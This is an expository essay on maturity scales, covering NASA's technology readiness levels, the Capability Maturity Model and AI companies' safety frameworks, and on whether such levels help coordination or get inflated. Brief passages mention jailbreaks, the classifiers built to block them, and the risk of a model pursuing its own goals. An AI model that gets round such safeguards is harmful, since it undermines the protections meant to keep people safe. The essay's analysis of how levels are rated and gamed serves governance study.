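# Maturity scales as a means of coordination between AI companies and regulators

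## Where maturity scales came from and what they rate

A maturity scale sorts things into ordered levels, usually between three and nine, by how developed or dependable they are. NASA uses one to rate how close a new technology is to working in space, and software companies have used another since the late 1980s to rate how disciplined their development work is. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published their own levels for their models' dangerous abilities and for the protections around those models. Engineers, managers, customers and regulators rarely know one another's work well enough to judge it in detail, so they use a shared set of levels to agree quickly on how far something has come and what must happen next. People who have worked with such scales disagree about how reliably the scales serve this purpose, and the disagreement now extends to AI companies and the governments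 that oversee them.

### An order without distances

Maturity scales are ordinal, meaning that their levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. On NASA's nine-level scale, moving from level 5 to level 6 may take ten times as much work as moving from 4 to 5, or half as much. Averages of levels and differences between them therefore have no meaning.

NASA's engineers rate a system no higher than its lowest-rated part, a rule that *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) calls the weakest-link approach. For example, a landing system might have two main parts, a camera at level 9 that has flown on an earlier mission and a radar at level 3 that has passed one proof-of-concept test. Under this rule, the system is at level 3. Averaging the two ratings would put it at level 6, the level NASA looks for in new technology at a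 project's preliminary design review, even though nobody has tried the radar outside a laboratory.

The design review in the example is a gate, meaning a decision that may be made only once the work has reached a stated level. Most arguments about maturity scales are about gates, because a wrong level does little harm if nobody has to act on it.

### NASA's technology readiness levels

NASA's scale grew out of the checks that crews and engineers make before a flight. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces it to 1969, when the agency was planning space stations and its planners proposed a "technology readiness review" to check whether anyone could build one yet. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived a first version with seven levels in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, but the agency did not formally define the levels until 1989.

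By then, NASA's research projects kept producing technology that later missions didn't use. Managers compared the successful hand-offs with the failed ones and found that the successful projects had brought their technology much closer to flight. In response, Sadin and two colleagues, Frederick Povinelli and Robert Rosen, wrote a paper that replaced four loose categories ("basic research", "feasibility", "development" and "demonstration") with the seven levels. They also wanted NASA to develop some technologies before any mission needed them. Those technologies would have no mission flight to test them on, so their developers needed another way to show how far they had progressed.

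In the 1989 scheme, levels described how mature a technology was, and a separate judgement determined how high a level each kind of component needed before it could go on a mission. Héder reports that electronic circuits could go at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7.

John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s. His 1995 white paper discussed each of the nine technology readiness levels (TRLs), with examples and a typical cost. The table briefly paraphrases his levels beside Beauchamp and Frerking's history of one technology, terrain-relative navigation. A lander with this technology photographs the ground as it descends and works out where it is by matching the pictures to images from orbit.

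| TRL | What the developers have shown | Terrain-relative navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A basic principle, observed and reported | 1989: a study for a Mars sample-return mission explores pinpoint landing |
| 2 | A possible application | 2004: engineers formulate the concept and the performance it would need |
| 3 | Proof, by analysis and experiment, that the key function can work | 2005: studies match features in descent images to images from Mars orbit |
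| 4 | Components that work together in a laboratory | 2007: the algorithms process data recorded on a sounding-rocket flight |
| 5 | Components that work together in a relevant environment | 2013: a real-time version runs fast enough on prototype hardware |
| 6 | A representative prototype that works in a relevant environment | 2015: the prototype runs in real time aboard a helicopter |
| 7 | A prototype, at or near full scale, that works in space | 2015: the prototype helps a test rocket make two pinpoint landings |
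| 8 | A finished system that has passed its tests for flight | 2020: the flight version completes its verification |
| 9 | A system that has worked on a real mission | 2021: it guides the Mars 2020 rover to the ground |

This technology took fifteen years to go from level 1 to level 2, then reached levels 6 and 7 in a single year. Costs also rise unevenly. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, expected level 4 to cost several times as much as level 3, and level 5 several times as much as level 4. Costs typically peak at level 8 and fall at level 9.

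Even at the agency that invented the scale, two of these ratings required judgement. The level 5 rating relied on laboratory tests, although the level asks for a relevant environment; the engineers relied on the fact that their short-range results scaled well to the distances of a Mars landing. Two rocket landings on Earth earned level 7 in 2015, although Mankins had written in 1995 that a level 7 demonstration must take place in space. Neither rating looks unreasonable.

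A TRL applies to a technology in a particular use. Equipment proven in Earth orbit may be far from ready for the surface of Mars, so an assessment has to begin with the developer and the customer agreeing on what the technology must do and where. Improvements to a technology start again at a lower level. NASA's example is the space shuttle's fuel cells, which were at level 9, while a newly proposed major improvement to them would have been at level 1.

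The scale spread from NASA to the US Defense Department through the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress. In 1999 the Senate's Armed Services Committee asked the GAO why weapons programmes ran so late and so far over budget. The GAO's investigators applied NASA's levels to technologies that the department had already included in its programmes, and found that they ranged from TRL 2 to TRL 9. They recommended that the department adopt the scale and refuse any technology below TRL 7. The department began to assess readiness this way, and its suppliers, including Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had to learn the levels too.

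Australia's defence department also adopted the scale after a review in 2003, the European Space Agency followed in the middle of that decade, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for it in 2013. In 2011 a group of experts advising the European Union on industrial technology proposed using TRLs across all publicly funded innovation. The EU's research programme Horizon 2020 put the proposal into effect from 2014, using a scale for spacecraft parts to rate projects in nanotechnology and computing as well. Héder argues that the levels lost much of their concrete meaning as their use spread.

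### The Capability Maturity Model

The other influential scale of the period describes the organisation that does the work, whereas a TRL describes one technology. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Defense Department, developed the scale. The department was buying more and more software from contractors, much of it late and faulty, and wanted a way to tell in advance which contractors could deliver.

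The institute began work in November 1986 with help from Mitre, a non-profit company that does research for the government. In September 1987, the institute released a short description of its framework and a questionnaire for rating an organisation. After four years of use, the framework became the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes the 1993 revision. From the start, a company could use the scale to assess itself and find out what to improve, and a customer could use it to evaluate a company before signing a contract.

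The model has five levels. At level 1, Initial, people improvise and abandon their plans in a crisis, and success depends on an exceptional manager and a seasoned team. At level 2, Repeatable, the organisation has basic project management: it makes commitments it can keep, tracks costs and schedules, and can repeat an earlier success on a similar project. At level 3, Defined, it has a written standard process that staff are trained to use and each project adapts to its needs. At level 4, Managed, it sets numerical goals for quality and keeps a database of measurements from all projects. At level 5, Optimizing, it uses those measurements to find the causes of defects and changes the process to prevent them from recurring.

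A CMM level is meant to indicate how predictable an organisation's results are, rather than to rate the software itself. Paulk and colleagues acknowledge that level 1 organisations frequently produce software that works, although it tends to be late and over budget. They attribute such successes to particular people, so a customer has little reason to expect the same result once those people leave. At higher levels, the range of likely outcomes should narrow.

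In the 1993 revision, the institute also rewrote the goals that an organisation must meet to reach each level. The new goals describe the state a process should be in instead of the results it should produce, and they omit subjective words such as "effective". This presumably made ratings easier to agree on, but it also moved what assessors check one step away from what customers care about.

The institute later merged the CMM with related models for systems engineering and product development, and released the result as Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) in 2000. CMMI kept the five levels but renamed some of them, so "Managed" is now level 2 instead of level 4. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology, bought the organisation behind CMMI in 2016 and runs it today.

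### Levels for AI models

AI companies set out their levels in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are modeled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which run from 1 to 4 and prescribe precautions based on how dangerous the organisms are. A bench and a sink are enough for work with harmless bacteria, while researchers who handle the Ebola virus at level 4 work in sealed suits or use sealed cabinets.

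Anthropic's first policy paired levels of capability with the protections each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause if its models were about to reach the next level before the protections were in place. In the first policy, "ASL-3" could mean either a class of model or the protections such a model needed. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024. Since then, the policy has used "ASL" for a stated level of safeguards and "capability threshold" for a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

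Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied safeguards to separate capability thresholds, so one model could stand at different points on different scales. The CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 safeguards against both misuse by customers and theft of the model by non-state attackers. The AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It required only the ASL-3 protections against theft, together with a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The next threshold for AI research, AI R&D-5, required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop thieves who work for states.

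OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 with four levels, from Low to Critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), keeps only the top two as thresholds and applies them to three kinds of capability that could each lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Capability | High | Critical |
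| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries a biological threat through its whole production cycle without human help |
| Cybersecurity | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
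| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would | It automates AI research fully; one sign is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have them in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework does not specify what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, and it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified them.

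Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which was in its third version by September 2025. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the points at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets them separately for each area of danger, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Despite their name, they do not form a single scale, and some areas have only one level.

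Two of the three frameworks changed, or began to change, during 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and appears to still be in force in December. It keeps the term ASL only for the protections that Anthropic already maintains on existing models. For more capable models, it describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make, and its thresholds have descriptive names instead of numbers. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework because the text no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The rewrite is apparently unfinished. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the April 2025 version on September 1, when it placed a model at Critical for the first time.

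These thresholds do not match neatly across companies. Anthropic's CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry come close, since both concern people with basic technical training and weapons that already exist. The thresholds for AI research match poorly. OpenAI's High level describes a capable assistant for every researcher, while Anthropic's AI R&D-4 described a full replacement for a junior researcher, so a model could easily have passed one and not the other. TRLs spread because the US Air Force, the European Space Agency and Boeing all adopted roughly the same nine levels, whereas each AI company has written its own levels and assigns its own ratings. Even so, according to GovAI, these frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

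### Four things that a level can rate

The scales described so far rate four different things. TRLs rate a technology's readiness. The CMM and CMMI rate an organisation's processes, whatever it builds. OpenAI's High and Critical, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's capability thresholds rate a model's dangerous capabilities. ASLs in their present sense rate the strength of safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories.

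A high rating is good news when a scale rates a technology, an organisation or a set of safeguards, but bad news when it rates dangerous capability. This difference is hard to see from the labels. The same table row contained "CBRN-3", which referred to a dangerous capability, and "ASL-3", which refers to a set of safeguards. OpenAI uses "High" for both, requiring a model that reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity to have security controls that meet the High standard. Neither rating is very informative without the other, because a model that could help a novice build a weapon is less worrying behind strong safeguards than behind weak ones, and strong safeguards around a harmless model are mostly unnecessary.

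The direction of a scale also affects whether an assessor, the person or body that assigns or checks a rating, should choose a lower or higher rating to be cautious when the evidence is thin. At NASA, a technology earns a level only if the assessor can answer yes to every question on a list and point to objective evidence for each answer, so doubt keeps the rating down. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it, so doubt pushed the rating up.

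Older scales and dangerous-capability scales also give the people whose work is rated opposite incentives. An engineer who wants a place on a mission would like a high TRL, so the usual fear is that the rating will be higher than the evidence warrants. A company that must delay a product once its model reaches Critical has reason to prefer a low rating, so the fear is that it will declare the level too late or not at all. Applying lessons from the older scales to dangerous capabilities therefore requires considering who gains from an error, and in which direction.

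Defenders of maturity scales hold that levels help organisations coordinate, because people who cannot judge one another's work can still agree in advance on what must happen when it reaches a given level. Sceptics argue that rewards and penalties distort the ratings, so a level becomes less trustworthy as soon as money or permission depends on it. Others object that even an honestly assigned level hides too much, because it reduces many separate facts to one label, and that people then read more into the label than it means.

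## The case that levels help organisations coordinate

NASA's researchers and mission planners used to disagree about when a technology was ready. When Stan Sadin and his two colleagues published their seven levels in 1989, they cited "the differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners" as a reason (quoted in Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015, *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*). A researcher who had watched a sensor work on a laboratory bench could sincerely call it ready, and the planner who had to launch it could disagree because the planner meant something else by the word. With levels, the planner can ask whether a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and the researcher can answer without knowing much about mission planning.

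Olechowski and colleagues describe the levels as a standard language between disciplines that is particularly useful when one group hands a technology over to another. But this language has not removed the original problem. Three decades after the NASA paper, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) that scientists, programme managers and systems engineers still viewed readiness "through their own lenses". Their assessments varied as a result, and some agencies had come to question whether assessments were worth doing.

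A common scale at least makes disagreements precise. The US Defense Department lets a weapons programme begin system development once its technologies have reached TRL 6, while the GAO thinks they should have reached TRL 7. The disagreement is over exactly one level, and the GAO has been able to estimate how much that level might affect development costs. *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs* (2007) reports that these costs grew by 8.4 percent on average in programmes that met the department's standard, and by 2.6 percent in those that met the higher one.

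### Focal points and the two-lab game

People sometimes need to make matching choices without agreeing on them first. Two friends who lose each other in a museum, with no phones, will probably both head for the entrance, because each expects the other to think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. It has to be obvious to everyone, but it need not be the best option. A supplier and an air force can both plan around TRL 7 as the moment to commit to a new aircraft if each expects the other to, even though nobody could prove that it is the ideal moment.

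A small game shows how this might work for AI companies. Two labs, A and B, are each deciding whether to add costly safeguards to their models. The table gives invented payoffs for each lab, with lab A's first.

| | B adds safeguards | B holds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A adds safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A holds out | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each lab does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If B adds safeguards, A gets 3 by adding them too and 2 by holding out. If B holds out, A gets 1 by also holding out and 0 by adding safeguards. Both labs would prefer to get 3 each, but if each suspects the other of holding out, they can get stuck at 1 each, because neither gains by adding safeguards alone. With these payoffs, adding safeguards is worthwhile for A only if A thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

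The labs could easily get stuck over timing. They may agree that models will eventually need stronger safeguards, while one has this year's models in mind and the other has next year's. Whichever moves first gets a payoff of 0 until the other follows, so both wait. If both have published the same level, for example "a model that can help a novice make a known weapon", and have said they'll add safeguards when they reach it, each has a reason to expect the other to move at that point. This only works if each can also tell when the other has reached that level.

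The result depends heavily on the payoff to a lab that holds out alone. If that payoff were 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the lone holdout would win the other lab's customers, A would do better by holding out whatever B did. A would get 4 rather than 3 if B added safeguards, and 1 rather than 0 if B held out. The same is true for B, so both labs would hold out and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both added safeguards. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A published level doesn't help here, because even a lab that is certain its rival will add safeguards does better by holding out.

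A penalty would change the outcome. If a regulator deducts 2 from any lab that holds out, a lone holdout gets 2 instead of 4, and two holdouts get −1 each. Adding safeguards is then the better choice whatever the other lab does. The regulator would still need a level, because it has to state the point at which the penalty applies.

### Gates fixed before the pressure arrives

An organisation can also use a level to hold itself to an earlier decision. Refusing an unready technology is easy before a project starts. Once the project is under way, a large engineering team is waiting for the technology, and anyone who asks for a delay puts the budget at risk. The GAO described this problem at the Pentagon in *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999). A programme manager who asked for another year to finish a technology could lose the funding for the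 next phase, and with it the support for the whole programme, so it was safer to carry on and hope. If the required level is already in the rules, the manager can refuse an unready technology by pointing to a standard that everyone accepted before they had a stake in the answer.

The commercial firms the GAO studied had gates of this kind, and most wanted the equivalent of TRL 8 before a new technology could go into a product. Hughes, a satellite maker, put off developing one satellite until its solar cells had matured, which took more than ten years. Ford's Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system that had reached TRL 8 because it was too expensive. The Army manager in charge of BAT, an anti-tank weapon that locates vehicles by their sound, however, had to accept technologies at TRL 2 and 3 with little information about them. The GAO concluded that managers needed authority to refuse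 a technology as well as a scale to judge it by.

The Defense Department later attached levels to its main decision points. It expects TRL 4 before technology development begins, TRL 6 before system development and TRL 7 before production.

Bill Curtis, one of the CMM's developers, made a similar argument about software in the mid-1990s. In *A Mature View of the CMM*, he observes that programmers' reviews of one another's code catch many defects, but are among the first things dropped when a project gets an absurdly short schedule. He therefore wants an organisation to learn to make realistic commitments, the substance of level 2, before it relies on such reviews. As a warning, he cites IBM's work on a new air traffic control system, where company officials admitted that their problems came from bypassing many of their own standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule.

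A maturity gate has little effect if programmes can bypass it. In a 2016 defence law, Congress gave the Pentagon a faster route for buying weapons, meant for prototypes and equipment that could reach troops within two to five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on this route started with immature technologies, according to GAO findings in Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). Many were below TRL 6 and some were below TRL 3. The GAO now recommends that these programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, which is close to what it told the department in 1999.

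### Evidence from weapons programmes

Most claims that readiness levels predict costs come from the GAO's 1999 study. It covered 23 technologies, 19 from five weapons programmes and four from Ford and Hughes. The GAO asked the managers of each technology to work out in retrospect what TRL it had been at when it entered its product.

Only four products had gone far enough to provide results. The Comanche helicopter, with five key technologies at TRL 3 to 5, had overrun its development budget by 101 percent and its schedule by 120 percent. BAT, at TRL 2 and 3, was 88 percent over budget and 62 percent late. Hughes's satellite, at TRL 6, and Ford's Jaguar, with two technologies at TRL 8, had no overruns.

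These four cases are weak evidence for levels. Both successes were commercial and both failures were military, so any other difference between a company like Ford and the US Army might explain the results. The GAO had picked its six firms because they were known for developing advanced products quickly. The managers chose the ratings after they knew how their projects had turned out, and a manager whose project had gone badly might have found it convenient to blame immature technology. The GAO itself noted that changes in funding and scope had also hurt the Comanche.

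Comparisons within the military half of the study are more convincing. The Comanche's engine and rotor, at TRL 5, caused few problems, while its avionics and infrared sensor, at TRL 3, contributed to the overruns. A new submarine and an amphibious vehicle started with technologies that research organisations had brought to TRL 6 or higher. Both projects had stayed within 15 percent of their estimates, although they were still at an early stage.

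The GAO repeated the comparison every year on larger groups. In 2006 it reviewed 52 programmes for *Defense Acquisitions*. Development costs had grown by 4.8 percent in programmes that began with mature technologies, and by 34.9 percent in the rest. The 2007 report, which covered 62 programmes, gave the most detail:

| Growth since the first full estimate | Mature at the start | Immature at the start |
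| --- | --- | --- |
| Development cost, weighted by programme size | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Development cost, simple average | 7% | 56% |
| Cost per unit, weighted by programme size | under 1% | 30% |
| Cost per unit, simple average | 21% | 31% |
| Delay | under 1 month | over 20 months |

Most people who cite these figures use the weighted averages, in which expensive programmes count for more. With the simple averages, which are in a footnote, the gap in development cost widens, but the gap in cost per unit shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 10. Only 16 percent of the assessed programmes had started with all their critical technologies mature, so the mature group contained about ten programmes at most, and one large programme could change its weighted average substantially.

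Nobody assigned programmes to the two groups at random, so those that started with mature technology may have been easier ones, such as upgrades to existing aircraft, and would probably have stayed closer to budget anyway. The data also came from the Defense Department, whose programme offices had reasons to rate their technologies generously. That seems a less serious problem, because generous ratings would probably have put some troubled programmes in the mature group and made the gap look smaller.

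Later statistical work is mixed. Olechowski and colleagues call the evidence limited. They cite a study of 37 weapons systems that linked guidance on technology maturity to smaller schedule overruns, and another study that found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and a programme's performance. GAO (2019) tested eight recommended practices on 17 programmes and linked three of them to lower cost and schedule growth, including having critical technologies close to their final form before development. A year later, GAO's table of statistically significant practices included an early design review but not technology maturity. Unit costs had fallen by 13.1 percent in programmes that held the review before system development and risen by 33.6 percent in those that did not. With so many comparisons among so few programmes, a practice could easily appear in the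 table or drop out of it by chance.

The GAO's 2019 report blamed rising costs in newer programmes partly on their failure to follow the recommended practices. In *Annual Weapons Acquisition Assessment*, published the same year, Peter Levine of the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses pointed out that the GAO had given no data to support this, and that spending had risen because the department was buying more weapons. After adjusting for quantity, the GAO's own numbers showed a gain of $3.9 billion in buying power.

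Together, the studies make it fairly likely that immature technology leads to overruns. But the case for levels also depends on people behaving differently because they have a scale, and the evidence for that is weaker. The department made TRLs compulsory in new programmes in 2001, but the GAO still listed seven programmes that had entered development with immature technologies between April 2005 and early 2007.

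Levine provides the best evidence that the scale had an effect. He credits the GAO's annual reports, which counted the programmes that had missed the department's own maturity standards, as a key factor in a reform law that Congress passed in 2009. Members of Congress could understand a count of programmes that had started too early, even though they could not have inspected the technologies in dozens of weapons. Later reports found that programmes were starting with better knowledge and getting better results, though with signs of backsliding.

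### Evidence for the Capability Maturity Model

In defence of the CMM, Curtis says that it concerns the processes through which people coordinate their work, and that coordination failures ruin many projects with talented staff. At level 3, staff share a process, so someone new to a project can quickly work out what to expect from everyone else. Hughes Aircraft's software engineers reported that a common engineering culture emerged when they reached this level.

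If that's right, organisations at higher levels should have fewer defects and smaller overruns. When Curtis wrote, the evidence was mostly case studies from companies that had adopted the model, many of them collected by Herbsleb and Zubrow in the same issue of the journal. Curtis said the Software Engineering Institute would have liked to run a controlled experiment but had found "few volunteers for the control group". Companies that adopt a demanding model and agree to describe the results are probably the ones for which it went well. Curtis acknowledged that many organisations had made no lasting gains after an assessment, and he blamed this mainly on poor execution. He may be right, but the case studies can't test the model if failures never count against it.

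Later evidence from the institute had similar weaknesses. In 2001 it surveyed all 132 organisations known to be at level 4 or 5. *The 2001 High Maturity Workshop* (Paulk and Chrissis, 2002) reports preliminary results from 41 of them. Organisations that sent someone to the accompanying workshop also had to write a summary of themselves, and many included charts of their progress. For example, Lockheed Martin charted the CMM's effect on productivity and on the number of defects found during testing, and Philips charted defects that appeared after release.

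The companies chose what to chart, and the workshop included no organisations from the lower levels to compare them with. Most of those that answered the survey also held a certificate under ISO 9001, an international quality standard, and ran a company-wide quality programme. It is therefore hard to say how much the CMM contributed, even where defects fell. The organisations also may not have deserved their levels, and the reliability of high ratings was one of the workshop's main themes.

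This evidence is weaker than the GAO's, which at least included programmes that had done badly. But it doesn't suggest that the CMM failed. Companies that kept records of their defects for years were presumably better at preventing them than those that kept none.

### The theory behind the AI tiers

AI companies' levels rest on similar ideas. When Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it also described its original hopes for the 2023 version. It had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching and training models, and so develop them faster. Other companies would introduce similar policies, in what Anthropic calls a race to the top. When a model reached an important capability threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. By the time models reached the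 highest levels, which would need safeguards no company could provide alone, governments would be ready to help.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave his own account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Before joining Anthropic, he had helped to develop and promote the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He lists three goals for such policies: companies would work urgently on safeguards, regulators could draw on practices that companies had already tried, and people would come closer to agreeing on the risks. None of these required an unbreakable promise. For the first, he thought it was enough that a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly associated with safety.

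Both accounts describe the same main success. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. The company focused on blocking help with chemical and biological weapons and built classifiers, separate systems that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. It activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

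Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very like the policy, mostly because the work required so much coordination inside the company. Researchers had to build the classifiers, and engineers had to run them cheaply on every relevant conversation. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure that outside platforms offering the models used the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. A public standard and an official responsible for meeting it gave them a common goal. Otherwise, he thinks, some teams would have made preventing jailbreaks a priority, others would not, and the protection would have been weak. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

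Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to put more work into protecting its model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model. Much of that work went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and he worries that more ordinary security suffered. Even within Anthropic, staff disagreed about what "ASL-3" meant. Some thought it covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. He thinks the company would probably have met that lower standard without the new limits.

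From this he concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the jailbreak goal was. The requirements staff expected at ASL-4, such as protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, seemed so far out of reach that the earlier urgency disappeared. He also felt pressure not to conclude that a model had reached the thresholds that would trigger those requirements.

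Having to justify decisions in writing also seems to have helped. In 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed its protections met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update.

Anthropic counts three successes outside the company: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, some companies built their own classifiers against biological weapons, and governments began to require companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic concedes that the consensus about risk it had hoped for mostly did not form, because it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

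All this testimony comes from people with a stake in the policy. Karnofsky promoted the original and then led its replacement, so he had reason both to credit the old version and to find fault with it. His account is more believable because it includes the doubts about security, but nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. The spread of frameworks is easier to verify, but it may not be due to Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky and METR were already promoting the idea in 2023, presumably to several companies, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written frameworks even if Anthropic had not gone first.

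The ASL-3 case is better evidence for gates than for focal points. Anthropic says that it could put these safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. In the two-lab game's terms, moving alone did not leave it with a payoff of 0, so it did not need to wait for a rival. It does not expect to manage the higher levels alone. It cites a report in which the research institute RAND says that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

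In its first post on such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, METR warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could. It therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if it had exhausted its other options and said openly that continuing was no longer safe.

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause across the industry was never a core goal of these policies, and he does not see better coordination of the race as a key goal either. "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem," he writes. He also denies that the present situation fits the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some unnamed companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity.

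The higher payoff for a lone holdout already allows for that sort of opportunism, so he may mean something stronger. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides are still better off if both hold back than if neither does. A company that would rather race than see everyone slow down might get 3 when neither lab adds safeguards and only 1 when both do. It would have no reason to want an agreement, and a shared level would not change that. Anthropic's own account is more hopeful, since two of its four aims depended on other companies or governments following its lead. Karnofsky does not rule out joint action either. He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked like a real alternative.

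## The case that levels get inflated once money depends on them

Gates and shared plans both depend on accurate ratings. When engineers use a level only to tell one another how far a piece of work has come, nobody gains much by exaggerating it. Once a contract or next year's funding depends on the level, the people who supply the evidence want a higher one, or a lower one where a high level is costly. The people who assign the rating may want the same.

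### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the general problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy to hold down prices. Each bank tended to choose whichever measure of money had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

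In his own account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the law as a humorous remark based on "some limited empirical observation". The slogan leaves out his further point that the authority setting a target may tolerate manipulation by the people it is supposed to control, because it wants to be able to claim success.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, stated a similar law in the mid-1970s. He wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Chicago, officials took elaborate precautions with the vote count and few with the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had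 until recently ignored the census. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both predict which way a measure will go wrong, but not by how much. Campbell's fits maturity scales better because the people whose work is being rated usually supply the evidence, whereas the relationships Goodhart described could break down without anyone misleading a central bank.

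Ratings can mislead in at least three ways, and Campbell described an example of each. A rating is inflated when it is higher than the evidence warrants. Some police departments under pressure to solve more crimes put off recording complaints until they had solved them, so their published success rates were wrong. A rating is gamed when an organization meets the wording of a level without having the quality that the level is meant to show. In Texarkana, companies whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test. The pupils earned their scores, but the scores no longer showed how much they had learned. People can also select what gets rated so that the result looks better. When managers at an employment office counted how many people each employee had placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases. A software company can do something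 similar by putting its best division forward for assessment and advertising the result as if it covered the whole firm.

A check that catches one of these problems may miss the others. A second assessor who reviews the same records can spot an inflated rating but would probably confirm a gamed one, because the records do meet the scale's wording. A rating based on a flattering choice of unit also passes, unless the customer asks which projects the assessor looked at.

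### How a CMM level became a condition for bidding

People who know the CMM well disagree about its original purpose. Curtis says that nobody devised it to evaluate bidders. In his account, it grew out of Watts Humphrey's work at IBM on why some software projects succeeded, and the Air Force later asked for a way to apply it to contractors. The CMMI Institute, which runs the model today, says its original purpose was to assess federal contractors. An interview with Humphrey in *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), an investigation for the business magazine *CIO*, partly reconciles the two accounts. The Air Force wanted help choosing contractors, but Humphrey found that all its projects were in trouble whoever did the work, so he decided to focus on improving the work.

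Over the next fifteen years, a low level came to cost contractors much more. In 1991, Bollinger and McGowan's *A critical look at software capability evaluations* criticised how the institute graded contractors. Humphrey and Curtis replied the same year, in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, that the institute told its evaluators not to base contract recommendations on maturity grades.

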